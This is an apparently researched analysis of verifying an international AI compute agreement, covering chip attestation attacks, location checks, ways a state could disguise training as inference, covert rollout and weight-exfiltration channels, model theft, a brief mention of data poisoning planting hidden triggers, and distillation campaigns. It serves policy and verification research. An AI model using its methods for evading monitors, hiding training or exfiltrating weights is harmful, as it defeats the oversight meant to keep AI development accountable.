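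Future chips could be designed so that a cheat gains nothing by stopping them from reporting. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit would block part of the chip's work unless it regularly received a new license. A cheat would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. The design can't be added to existing chips. Petrie intends it mainly to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars and treats a state as a more ambitious test.

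### Why a state is the hardest opponent

Chipmakers developed attestation as part of confidential computing, which runs code in a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. This separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). A bank, for example, can rent a cloud server without showing the cloud company its accounts.

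Under an AI agreement, the state suspected of cheating operates the chips, so it can keep them for years, take some to a laboratory and practice on spares. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia didn't design its confidential computing to resist advanced attackers with physical access, who might be able to extract the keys with laboratory instruments. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the unsolved research problems.

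A state that controls a chipmaker could fake a chip's reports without extracting its keys. It could have the company keep copies of the keys, give two chips the same identity, or approve firmware that misreports what a chip is doing. Washington would worry about this with Huawei's chips, and Beijing with Nvidia's.

Inspecting a chip's design might not show whether its reports can be trusted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey which concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For example, a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon, and no software update could repair the damage.

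### Attacks on confidential computing in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 academic researchers published at least three attacks on confidential computing that needed direct access to the server's hardware. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older generation of Intel server processors, according to Intel (2025). They could expose attestation keys. Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks.

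In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extended the problem to the newest Intel and AMD systems. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia GPUs, because Nvidia's system relies on the confidential-computing features of the server's main processor. An attacker could then run AI work without the promised protections.

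*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack took about 15 minutes and that the researchers' forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing meaningless fingerprints. It also says Intel can't fix the weakness by updating the processor's internal code. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to protect against physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack, and reported that software countermeasures exist but are likely to be expensive.

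The 2026 paper *TDXRay* describes a different weakness, which lets a malicious cloud operator infer some of a customer's protected data. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says customers can prevent this by following its programming advice. The attack threatens the secrecy of data more than the accuracy of chip reports, so it matters less for catching a cheating state.

The vendors' reply is reasonable for cloud customers, since a cloud company that opened its own servers to steal their data would risk its business. But it doesn't help a treaty verifier. If university researchers could do this for under $1,000, a verifier should assume that a government can too, and trust reports from today's chips no more than the owner's own claims.

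### What signal delay can prove

A verifier can learn something about a chip's location by timing its answer to a message from a "landmark" server at a known place:

maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose the chip replies to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds. It is then at most 1,000 kilometers away if the signal traveled through fiber, and at most 1,500 kilometers away even if the signal traveled at the full speed of light. Mainland China is more than 1,800 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there. With several landmarks, the verifier can narrow the area further.

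A slow reply proves very little, because the owner can always add a delay. A verifier therefore has to set a deadline and investigate every chip that misses it, including those whose owners are complying but have poor connections.

The verifier also has to choose the right speed for converting reply times into distances. Ordinary internet traffic travels at roughly four-ninths of the speed of light, partly because cables take detours. If the verifier assumes that speed, it will conclude that a chip that replies in 3 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometers away. But the chip could be 300 kilometers away on a straight private fiber, or nearly 450 on a radio link. Avellar and Grunewald list fast private links among the ways to evade the check. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light, though its estimate of the chip's location would be less precise.

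Satellite positioning can't reliably verify a chip's location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that attackers can fake GPS signals and that real signals often can't get through a data center's walls.

The delay calculation also assumes that the reply comes from the chip itself. If a state has copied the chip's key, another computer near the landmark can answer while the chip is used elsewhere. This is why Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security issue. According to The Decoder, Nvidia's optional location software uses the GPU's confidential-computing features, so weaknesses in those features could undermine it too. A state that took control of a landmark server could falsify the timing.

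Delay checks are still good value against smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tried a basic version on H100s. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. But the checks miss chips diverted during shipping, before anyone has connected them.

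### Protecting and sampling the chips

One remedy is to make tampering leave visible signs or destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Verifiers could also identify a chip by its physical quirks. Tee and Happel used small differences between GPUs as a fingerprint, which a state can't copy as it would copy a key. They re-identified up to 100% of the chips in small-scale tests, but those tests don't show how the method would work on a national stock. If it wrongly rejected one chip in 1,000, a check of 1.2 million chips would produce 1,200 false alarms.

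To look for altered hardware, Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of manufactured chips. As in the search for missing chips, a sample of 300 would probably expose changes to 1% of the stock. Destroying that many H100s would cost about $9.3 million. If a manufacturer had altered every chip, one sample would be enough, provided that inspectors knew the honest design and could recognize the difference.

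Avellar and Grunewald propose a gentler check for export controls, in which officials pick chips at random and the owner has to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline helps show that a chip was already in the right country. It would be too long for an agreement with China, because a truck or plane could bring a chip from a hidden site in that time. Inspectors already at the data center could instead ask to see the chip within the hour.

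### Measuring from outside the chip

Another approach doesn't rely on the chips' own reports. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a tapping device on every cable between a data center and the outside world. Like the taps between chips, these devices would give the verifier only digital fingerprints of the data, called hashes. The verifier would later pick some hashes at random, and the prover would have to deliver the matching data to a separate secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

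Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* claims that the two sides need to trust only physics and basic cryptography, not each other's electronics. A simple optical part splits the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the prover can see everything the verifier receives and confirm that no secrets are leaving. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, and neither can choose the result.

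The same idea can extend to checking the delivered data. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that each government rerun the declared work on computers it trusts, and that the two results be compared under controlled conditions.

This argument is convincing on its main point, that rival governments don't need to agree on a trusted chip, though they would still need guards. The device makes it hard to send a forbidden model out through the cables, but it doesn't stop a state from training one inside the building. Someone could then carry the model out, since one with 100 billion weights fits on a 200-gigabyte drive. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone monitors the building and leave undeclared chips out of their design. The system overview published by MIRI also treats physical security as a prerequisite and doesn't rely on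 seals or signing keys alone.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first, while the parties develop tamper-resistant reporting.

### What a fake is worth and how it could fail

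A successful fake gives a state more freedom to use chips that the verifier already knows about, but it doesn't give the state any new chips. At the speed in the MIRI example, 1,000 declared H100s with forged reports would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. A state could also fake the chips' location and move them to a secret site, perhaps leaving dummy servers behind, but inspectors who switched the servers on would discover the swap. The times in the table are guesses, except for the 15-minute figure.

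| Fake | What it frees | Time needed | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports signed with copied keys | Declared chips whose keys the state has copied | Months of preparation, then perhaps 15 minutes per server | Broken seals, one key in use at two places, a physical fingerprint that doesn't match |
| False reports built in by the manufacturer | Any chip the company makes | A year or more before the chips ship | Sampled chips that differ from the design, company staff |
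| Faster replies over private links | Chips up to a few hundred kilometers from their declared site | Weeks to months | Closer landmark servers, a visit |
| Silence | Perhaps a few hundred chips in a stock of 1.2 million | None | More silent chips than breakdowns explain |

If servers hold eight chips each, a state would have to open 1,500 of them to forge reports for 12,000 chips. At 15 minutes each, that is 375 hours of work, or about two weeks for five technicians. Cameras and seals would make the work much riskier.

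The forged reports would have to pass every check. If 1,000 chips report once a day for twelve days, the state has to forge 12,000 reports. If one forgery in 10,000 fails at random, the chance of at least one failure is 70%. If one in a million fails, the chance is about 1%. A state that had rehearsed on identical equipment might achieve the lower failure rate. But its forgeries would probably share the same flaw, so a change in the verifier's questions could expose all of them at once.

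A failed report exposes the scheme only if someone examines the chip. Genuine reports will sometimes fail too. If one in 10,000 does, a stock of 1.2 million chips reporting daily produces 120 such failures a day, and the state can blame a software bug when its forged reports fail. If inspectors always recognize a forgery when they examine a server, they have a 70% chance of catching the state in the first example by following up every failed report, and an 11% chance by following up one in ten.

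## Disguising training as permitted work in declared data centers

A state can also lie about what its chips are doing without tampering with the chips or their reports. The most useful lie would be to declare training as inference, because an agreement that stopped new training would probably still let companies run finished models. If this worked, the state could train on its whole legal stock of chips without hiding any. The verifier therefore has to distinguish training from inference, preferably without reading the owner's code.

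### How training differs from inference

Training and inference use the same chips and much of the same arithmetic, but they move very different amounts of data. The LessWrong analysis *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (Clymer, 2026) starts from Google's usage in late 2025, about 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100 equivalents. That is about 6,200 tokens a second for a rack of 100 H100 equivalents, or roughly 20 KB/s of text. The fast cables that join racks for training carry about 400 GB/s, 20 million times as much.

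Training also takes at least 16 bytes of memory per weight, while inference takes one or two, plus room for the conversations in progress. If a verifier could ensure that the permitted model filled most of a server's memory, little would be left for training.

Inference is also easier to repeat than training, because every answer starts from the same fixed weights, while each training step starts from weights that the previous step changed. To repeat one training step of a model with a trillion weights, a verifier would need about 16 terabytes of saved state, compared with about 2 megabytes for a prompt of a million tokens.

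Finally, training and inference draw current in different patterns. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip while it was idle or running a language model. Software fitted only to those recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 188 bursts of training inside declared inference. The software detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. In two earlier studies, software fitted to labeled examples of training reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell to between 43% and 88% for some disguises that were not in those examples.

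A state could attack this check by running hidden training while the verifier records the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. The experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, and the hidden jobs were not tuned to fool the detector. An operator can change a chip's power draw by changing the size of the matrices it multiplies, so a state could probably hide training better than the experiment did.

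### Limiting links, memory and spare capacity

A verifier could make training impractical instead of trying to recognize it. Clymer suggests unplugging the fast cables between racks and limiting each rack's remaining connection to 100 KB/s, about five times what inference needs. At that speed, one full set of gradients for a model with 100 billion weights would take 23 days to send. Covenant-72B was trained with compressed updates of about 2 GB every 20 minutes, and sending just one of them would take five and a half hours.

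Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lists similar limits, including caps on a chip's operations per second and memory speed. A cap on operations should slow training more than text generation, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for memory. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that divides chips into small pods, throttles the traffic to each and sends users' requests to pods at random. Random routing makes it harder for one pod to pass its results to a chosen partner.

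Verifiers could also wipe the chips' memory regularly to destroy a hidden model before it becomes useful. They would make the chips fill their memory with random-looking data, then request samples at short notice. A chip that had kept other data could not return the samples in time. The wipe has to be almost complete, since a 1 GB model takes up only 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each.

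MIRI's system overview estimates that wiping a whole pod's fast memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. In an early test, the engineering firm Amodo Design reportedly spent about a day on one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping the drives outside the monitored racks would avoid the slowest part of the wipe.

The remaining measure is a form of compute accounting, which Clymer calls proof of work or proof of memory. The verifier measures how much computing power or memory the declared requests need and compares it with what the servers have. If a rack has 100 H100e and its declared work needs only 93, the owner has to explain the other seven.

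### Re-running outputs exactly

This accounting, like any check on what a server sends out, depends on re-running recorded requests and getting the same answers. This is difficult because chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. If a chip keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, it gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.01. GPUs add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are processing together. According to Clymer, existing prototypes therefore allow about 1% of output to go unexplained, and a state could hide its own data in that 1%.

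Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. On rented Nvidia GPUs with standard software, he got identical results down to the last bit when he kept the chip model, software versions, number format and division of the model among chips the same. The only other thing he needed to know was the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip was handling at once. An owner would therefore need to log one extra number for each pass through the model. The exceptions were some models compressed to integers, for which one piece of software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

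Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. Cankaya tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights. A verifier could therefore check a chip's work without owning the same chip, though the program isn't optimized for speed.

Others have changed the inference software so that batch size doesn't affect its results. One version reduced the chips' throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports very little loss. *Vosti* (2026) presents an inference system with machine-checked proofs that its results don't depend on batching or caching.

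With exact re-running, a single mismatch is evidence of a false record or a fault, so the verifier no longer has to argue about whether a 1% mismatch rate is normal. If 0.01% of outputs are false, finding one takes about 30,000 random checks, by the rule of thumb for sampling chips. But a match proves only that the declared program ran. The verifier still has to know that the program is harmless, and Plan A addresses this with a list of approved models and code.

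### Reinforcement learning on permitted servers

These measures work best against training that looks like training. Reinforcement learning is harder to catch because most of its computation goes into rollouts, and generating a rollout is inference. A state that already has a strong permitted model could improve it this way without a large new pretraining run. Clymer assumes that a state has declared 95% of its compute and hidden 5%, and describes this cycle:

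1. The hidden chips update the model.
2. The state loads the new weights onto declared inference servers.
3. Those servers generate rollouts while appearing to answer customers.
4. The best rollouts go back to the hidden chips, which learn from them.

Of China's 1.2 million legal and domestic H100e, 60,000 would be hidden and 1.14 million declared. The hidden share could easily be larger, since the upper end of Plan A's estimate was almost a sixth of China's chips.

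Loading the weights is the slow part. A model of 100 GB is too big for a 100 KB/s link, so Clymer supposes that the state divides it into about 32 independent parts, called experts, and puts one on each rack. Each part is about 3 GB:

3,000,000 KB ÷ 100 KB/s = 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours

Developers normally update a model every few minutes during reinforcement learning, so this is about a hundred times slower. Clymer thinks training could tolerate the delay because rollouts are getting longer and models can learn from slightly outdated ones.

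The state then has to get the rollouts out of the declared data center and to its hidden chips. A verifier who re-runs outputs would notice that the rollouts don't come from the declared model, unless the state hides them in the 1% of output that the verifier can't explain by re-running. The state would lose 99% of the rollouts this way, but the hidden chips could only process about 5% of them anyway. Clymer cites several papers in which models learned about as fast from a small, well-chosen share of their rollouts as from all of them.

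Nobody has shown the whole cycle working. INTELLECT-2 used four times as much compute to generate rollouts as to learn from them. At that ratio, hidden chips making up 5% of the stock could learn from the rollouts of another 20%. The remaining 75% would help only if choosing among more rollouts made the chosen ones much better. The 3 GB experts come from a different experiment. Still, there is some evidence for each part of the cycle, and a state could test the combination in advance on its own chips.

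### Three thresholds

Clymer concludes that link limits and today's prototypes would hardly slow this scheme. He would trust verification to slow training substantially if it met any one of three conditions:

- **Accounting for more than 95% of the servers' computation or memory.** The state could then misuse less than 5% of its declared chips, about as much compute as it had hidden.
- **Wiping memory every few minutes.** In one minute, a 100 KB/s link can deliver only 6 MB of a 3 GB expert.
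- **Reducing covert channels to less than 0.01% of output.** The state could then extract only one rollout in 10,000, whereas published methods already lose performance when they keep one in 16.

The 95% figure depends on how many chips the state is assumed to have hidden. If it had hidden only 1%, the verifier would have to account for about 99% of the declared compute to keep misuse of that compute from exceeding the hidden stock.

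Clymer spent about a week on his analysis, and when he published it he knew of no prototype that met any of the conditions. He later wrote that re-running outputs and proof of memory were "probably workable" at short notice. He had already doubted that wipes were practical, and MIRI's estimates support that doubt, since a pod can't be wiped every few minutes if each wipe takes tens of minutes. A half-hour wipe every four hours would take up an eighth of the pod's working time, and the state could still load an expert of about 1.2 GB between wipes.

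### Closing the remaining channels

One countermeasure relies on how little information inference needs. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) defines a property that inference has and, it argues, frontier training necessarily lacks. Each output of an inference server depends on a fixed model, a small input and a little computation. Training on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much input as a million-token prompt. A state could split the run into steps as small as that prompt, but each step would depend on the run's latest checkpoint, which is about 8 million times as large as the prompt for a model with a trillion weights.

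The paper argues that even training algorithms designed to pass the test would fail it. Undeclared weights would also fail, because the verifier couldn't reproduce their outputs from the fixed model. The test would not stop a state from collecting the permitted model's answers and training on them elsewhere.

Data might also bypass the cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a MIRI study, lists radio signals, sound, power lines and cooling water as possible routes. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips sent 100 kilobits per second through 15 centimeters of concrete. The capacity of any such channel has a physical limit:

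maximum speed = frequency band × log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise)

Verifiers can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and raise the noise with jammers. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide channel to one kilobit per second, they would have to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI expects that enclosures, filters, sensors and inspections could limit leaks to a few kilobits per second, for 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the monitored racks, plus the cost of guards. Its estimates come from three weeks of desk research, and it has not built a prototype.

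A bound of 5 kilobits per second would be very effective against smuggling weights. At that rate, sending a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take three and a half years, and sending a 3 GB expert would take 56 days. The bound would be less effective against rollouts. By Clymer's figures, eight racks handle about 160 KB/s of text, so 5 kilobits per second is 0.4% of their traffic, which is 40 times his threshold. A state might also disguise weights as prompts, send them in through the monitored cable, and return genuine answers to them. To stop this, verifiers would have to screen prompts as well as re-run outputs.

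Plan A would combine most of these measures, but its design has open questions. AI agents that watch video need far more than 100 KB/s, and a link fast enough for video could also carry new weights. Nobody knows how much limiting bandwidth would slow training at frontier scale. Re-running requests on the verifier's computers would expose the owner's models and customers' messages to a rival.

Zero-knowledge proofs could solve that last problem by letting the owner prove that a declared model produced an answer without revealing the model. MIRI's overview cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. That is thousands of times longer than the pass took, so a verifier could request proofs for only a tiny random sample.

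*The Closing Window* (2026) describes cruder options for governments that don't trust any of these measures. They could demand full visibility into every job, or power off the chips and let inspectors confirm it. The second option would end all income from inference.

### Splitting a job to stay under a limit

A state that is allowed some training could instead divide a forbidden run into pieces that each look small enough to be permitted. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. A developer could run the pieces one after another, passing on the partly trained weights, or run them side by side under different accounts. It could also add activity that makes a job look like a weather simulation or an inference service.

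Seferis and Fist describe a two-step method for cloud companies. The company first compares each job's total operations, speed and traffic between servers with set limits. It classifies a job above all three limits as training, and a job above one or two as potentially training. It then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran in sequence or exchanged a lot of data, and reports the customer if the total is too high. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist would start looking at single jobs of 10²⁴.

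The speed limit works well against training split into a sequence of jobs. A run of 10²⁶ operations that has to finish within three years needs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the top speed of roughly 1,100 H100s, however many jobs the developer splits it into. Adding fake work to disguise a job doesn't help much either, because the job still includes all the computation that training needs.

Seferis and Fist identify one case that defeats their method, in which parallel jobs train while exchanging almost no data. Their algorithm has a related gap because its second step considers only jobs that the first step flagged. A job on a single server might stay under all three limits, so a thousand such jobs could be left out of the total. The method also flags many jobs. A large chatbot service can perform more than 10²⁴ operations in a day, so inspectors would still need another way to tell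 whether a large inference service is genuine.

The proposal is a set of algorithms supported by argument but not tested on real jobs. It also assumes that there are fewer than ten cloud companies, all honest, and that they know their customers and share records. Under a treaty, those companies would answer to the government suspected of cheating, so inspectors would need their own measurements.

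### What better algorithms would change

Limits on communication work only as long as training needs much more of it than inference does, and Clymer sees no fundamental reason why that should last. Developers might split a model into thousands of experts of 5 to 10 MB, small enough to load between frequent wipes, though he knows of no near-frontier model built that way. They might also compress updates much further. Or they could give up on large runs, train thousands of small models, one on each rack, to find better algorithms, and send out only the results.

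He guesses that working around the strict measures would take at least a year, unless AI systems were doing much of the research. Governments could use that time to develop security features for the chips themselves. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict data as well as compute and algorithms.

Accounting for the servers' work should hold up better against improved algorithms than slow links would, because a chip that is busy with permitted work has no time for secret work. But better algorithms would still let a state do more with the few percent of computing time that the verifier couldn't account for.

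### How much declared compute a state could misuse

The shares below show how much of a state's declared compute would remain open to secret rollouts if the verifier used each measure alone. They assume the state has 1.14 million declared H100e and 60,000 hidden ones. Because the declared chips are already running, the state could start the rollouts within days of preparing its software.

| Measure | Share open to misuse | What could give it away | Evidence so far |
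|---|---|---|---|
| Links limited to 100 KB/s | Nearly all | Traffic that isn't normal text | Simple equipment, effect on frontier training untested |
| Power signatures | Nearly all, though under 0.1% for training steps | Alarms, if the reference recording is sound | One GPU |
| Re-running outputs, with 1% unexplained | Nearly all, but only 1% of the output can leave | Too many mismatches | Prototypes |
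| Exact re-running | Nearly all, but results can leave only by side channels | A single mismatch | Tested on rented GPUs, without a hostile owner |
| Accounting for 95% of the work | 5%, or 57,000 H100e | Servers that do less declared work than they could | No known prototype at this level |
| Accounting for 99% of the work | 1%, or 11,400 H100e | The same | None |
| Wipes every four hours | Nearly all, but only with experts of up to about 1.2 GB | Wrong or late answers to memory checks | Early tests, much too slow |

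*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds the same pattern across a wider set of tools. The tools best suited to verifying a treaty are mostly speculative or still in need of research, and the ones ready for use are a poor fit for treaties.

Re-running and accounting would work best together, since re-running restricts what leaves the servers and accounting restricts the chips' spare time. If accounting covered 95% of declared compute, the state would have its 60,000 hidden chips and up to 57,000 declared ones, about twice as much compute as it had hidden.

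## Stealing or distilling models instead of training them

A limit on training compute restrains a state only if the state has to do the training itself. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times the compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow, but anyone with a copy of its weights could run the model without doing any training that inspectors could find. A state could get the weights by hacking an AI company or recruiting one of its employees. It could also make a rougher copy by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Neither method changes the number of chips a state owns, so a verifier who only counts chips would miss both.

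### What a thief needs

The size of the file that holds a model's weights is easy to work out:

file size = number of weights × bytes per weight

AI companies rarely publish the number of weights in their best models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 1 terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over a 1 gigabit per second connection would take 2.2 hours. A thief could also spread the copying over a month at about 3 megabits per second, which is less than one high-definition video stream uses.

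Some of the measures against secret training would also make theft harder. At 100 KB/s, the limit Clymer suggests for each rack, sending the model file from one rack would take 116 days. A thief who controlled a hundred racks could send it in just over a day, but a verifier who recomputed the outputs would notice. Confidential computing works better against thieves than against cheating states, because a hacker usually has no physical access to the chips. An employee could get around the limits on the cables by carrying the file out on a drive.

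The thief also needs the code that describes how the weights fit together, and software to run the model efficiently. Both would probably be on the servers the weights came from. Running a model takes less know-how than training one. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, notes that major American companies run Chinese models on their own servers. But those models come with published instructions, and a stolen model designed for Google's or Amazon's own chips would take more work to run on Huawei's.

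Lohn thinks China's reasons for stealing AI used to be limited but are growing. The best models now give an advantage in hacking, and some aren't available to the public. He says China would have to steal Mythos, a model Anthropic has kept from general release, to find out what it can do. He also says AI companies have little experience with sophisticated espionage. But Beijing worries about depending on foreign technology, and researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. A government that used a stolen model in its military would have to wonder whether it contained one.

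In January 2026, a former Google engineer became the first person convicted in the United States of economic espionage involving AI. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, he stole more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. The case shows that an insider can take a great deal, but it did not involve model weights, so it is weak evidence about how well companies guard their models.

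### Running a stolen model

The trillion-weight model needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory for its weights, plus room for the conversations in progress. Sixteen H100s would be enough, and a state could own that many without registering them, even under MIRI's revised definition.

Suppose those 16 chips serve 50 AI agents at once and write 20 tokens a second for each. That makes 1,000 tokens a second, or about 62 per chip, which matches the average implied by Google's usage in late 2025. The number of chips for a larger operation is then

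H100e = agents × tokens per second for each agent ÷ 62.5

| Use of the model | Tokens per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 50 agents | 1,000 | 16 |
| 1,000 agents | 20,000 | 320 |
| 1 million people, 5,000 tokens a day each | 174,000 at peak times | 2,800 |
| 10,000 agents | 200,000 | 3,200 |
| 100,000 agents | 2 million | 32,000 |

The agents work around the clock, and human users' peak use is three times their average. The real figures could be several times higher or lower. Google's average covers many models, most of them probably smaller than this one. It also includes text that the models read as well as text they write. Agents that read long documents would need more chips, while newer chips and better software would reduce the number.

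Even so, the quantities are small compared with those in the smuggling cases. The roughly 1,800 H100e that reached China in Operation Gatekeeper could run about 5,600 agents. A government that wanted a stolen model for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory could run it on a few hundred chips, while one that wanted to replace much of its workforce would need a large data center.

### Improving a stolen model

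A thief can adapt the model with far less compute than its developer used to train it. The developers of Olmo 3, an open American model, used about 20 billion tokens of example answers in one stage of its training. If the stolen model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, training it on that much text takes

6 × 100 billion × 20 billion = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

At the speed in the MIRI example, 1,000 H100s would finish the run in about three and a half hours. The run is just above the level at which the draft treaty requires approval, so one on slightly less text would fall below it. Such a run could specialize the model or train away its refusals to help with weapons. The cluster would need at least 200 H100s to hold the 16 terabytes required at 16 bytes per weight.

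Reinforcement learning could improve the model further but takes more compute. Generating 100 billion tokens of rollouts at 62.5 tokens per second per chip would take 1,000 H100e about 18 days, or less with large batches. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how far a frontier model would improve with this much extra training. A thief who wanted the next generation of models would still need the compute for a full training run, and would lack much of the developer's unwritten knowledge of how to do one. Leaked algorithms could reduce that compute and speed up a covert project.

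### How distillation works

A state doesn't need to break in if the company sells access to its model. Distillation over the internet has three steps:

1. The distiller sends the stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of prompts.
2. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers.

The original version of distillation, from 2015, trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, explains that companies don't reveal enough about their models' outputs for that. Distillers instead work with the text alone. They can also have the teacher grade the student's answers or write practice tasks for it.

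Companies legally and commonly distill their own models, but disputes arise when a competitor distills a model in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies that want access go through resellers, who operate large numbers of fraudulent accounts. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes one wholesaler that supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of usage a day.

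### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. The first three rows come from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), and the rest from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is one request and its answer.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Before late February |
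| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Before late February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Before late February |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

The campaigns in the September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Alibaba alone peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Some exchanges produced no training text. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

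Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI said on September 30 that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked its core to people connected with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The House committee reports that Google found one campaign that sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini models, and that attacks on Gemini came from other countries as well as China.

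The US government has gone further than the companies. On September 8 the NSA, FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the six firms' AI strategy and said Beijing was "likely" aware of it, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

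The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Beijing rejected the agencies' claims. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's allegations.

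Anthropic's accusations are fairly specific. It says it traced accounts to named companies through internet addresses, payment methods and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it has not published the records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China. The agencies named five of the same companies, though they may have relied partly on what the American developers told them. Large-scale distillation probably took place, but it is much less certain how much it contributed to the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measure this.

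### How much capability carries over

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build Olmo 3, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks this is enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about as much text as some smaller models see in their whole training.

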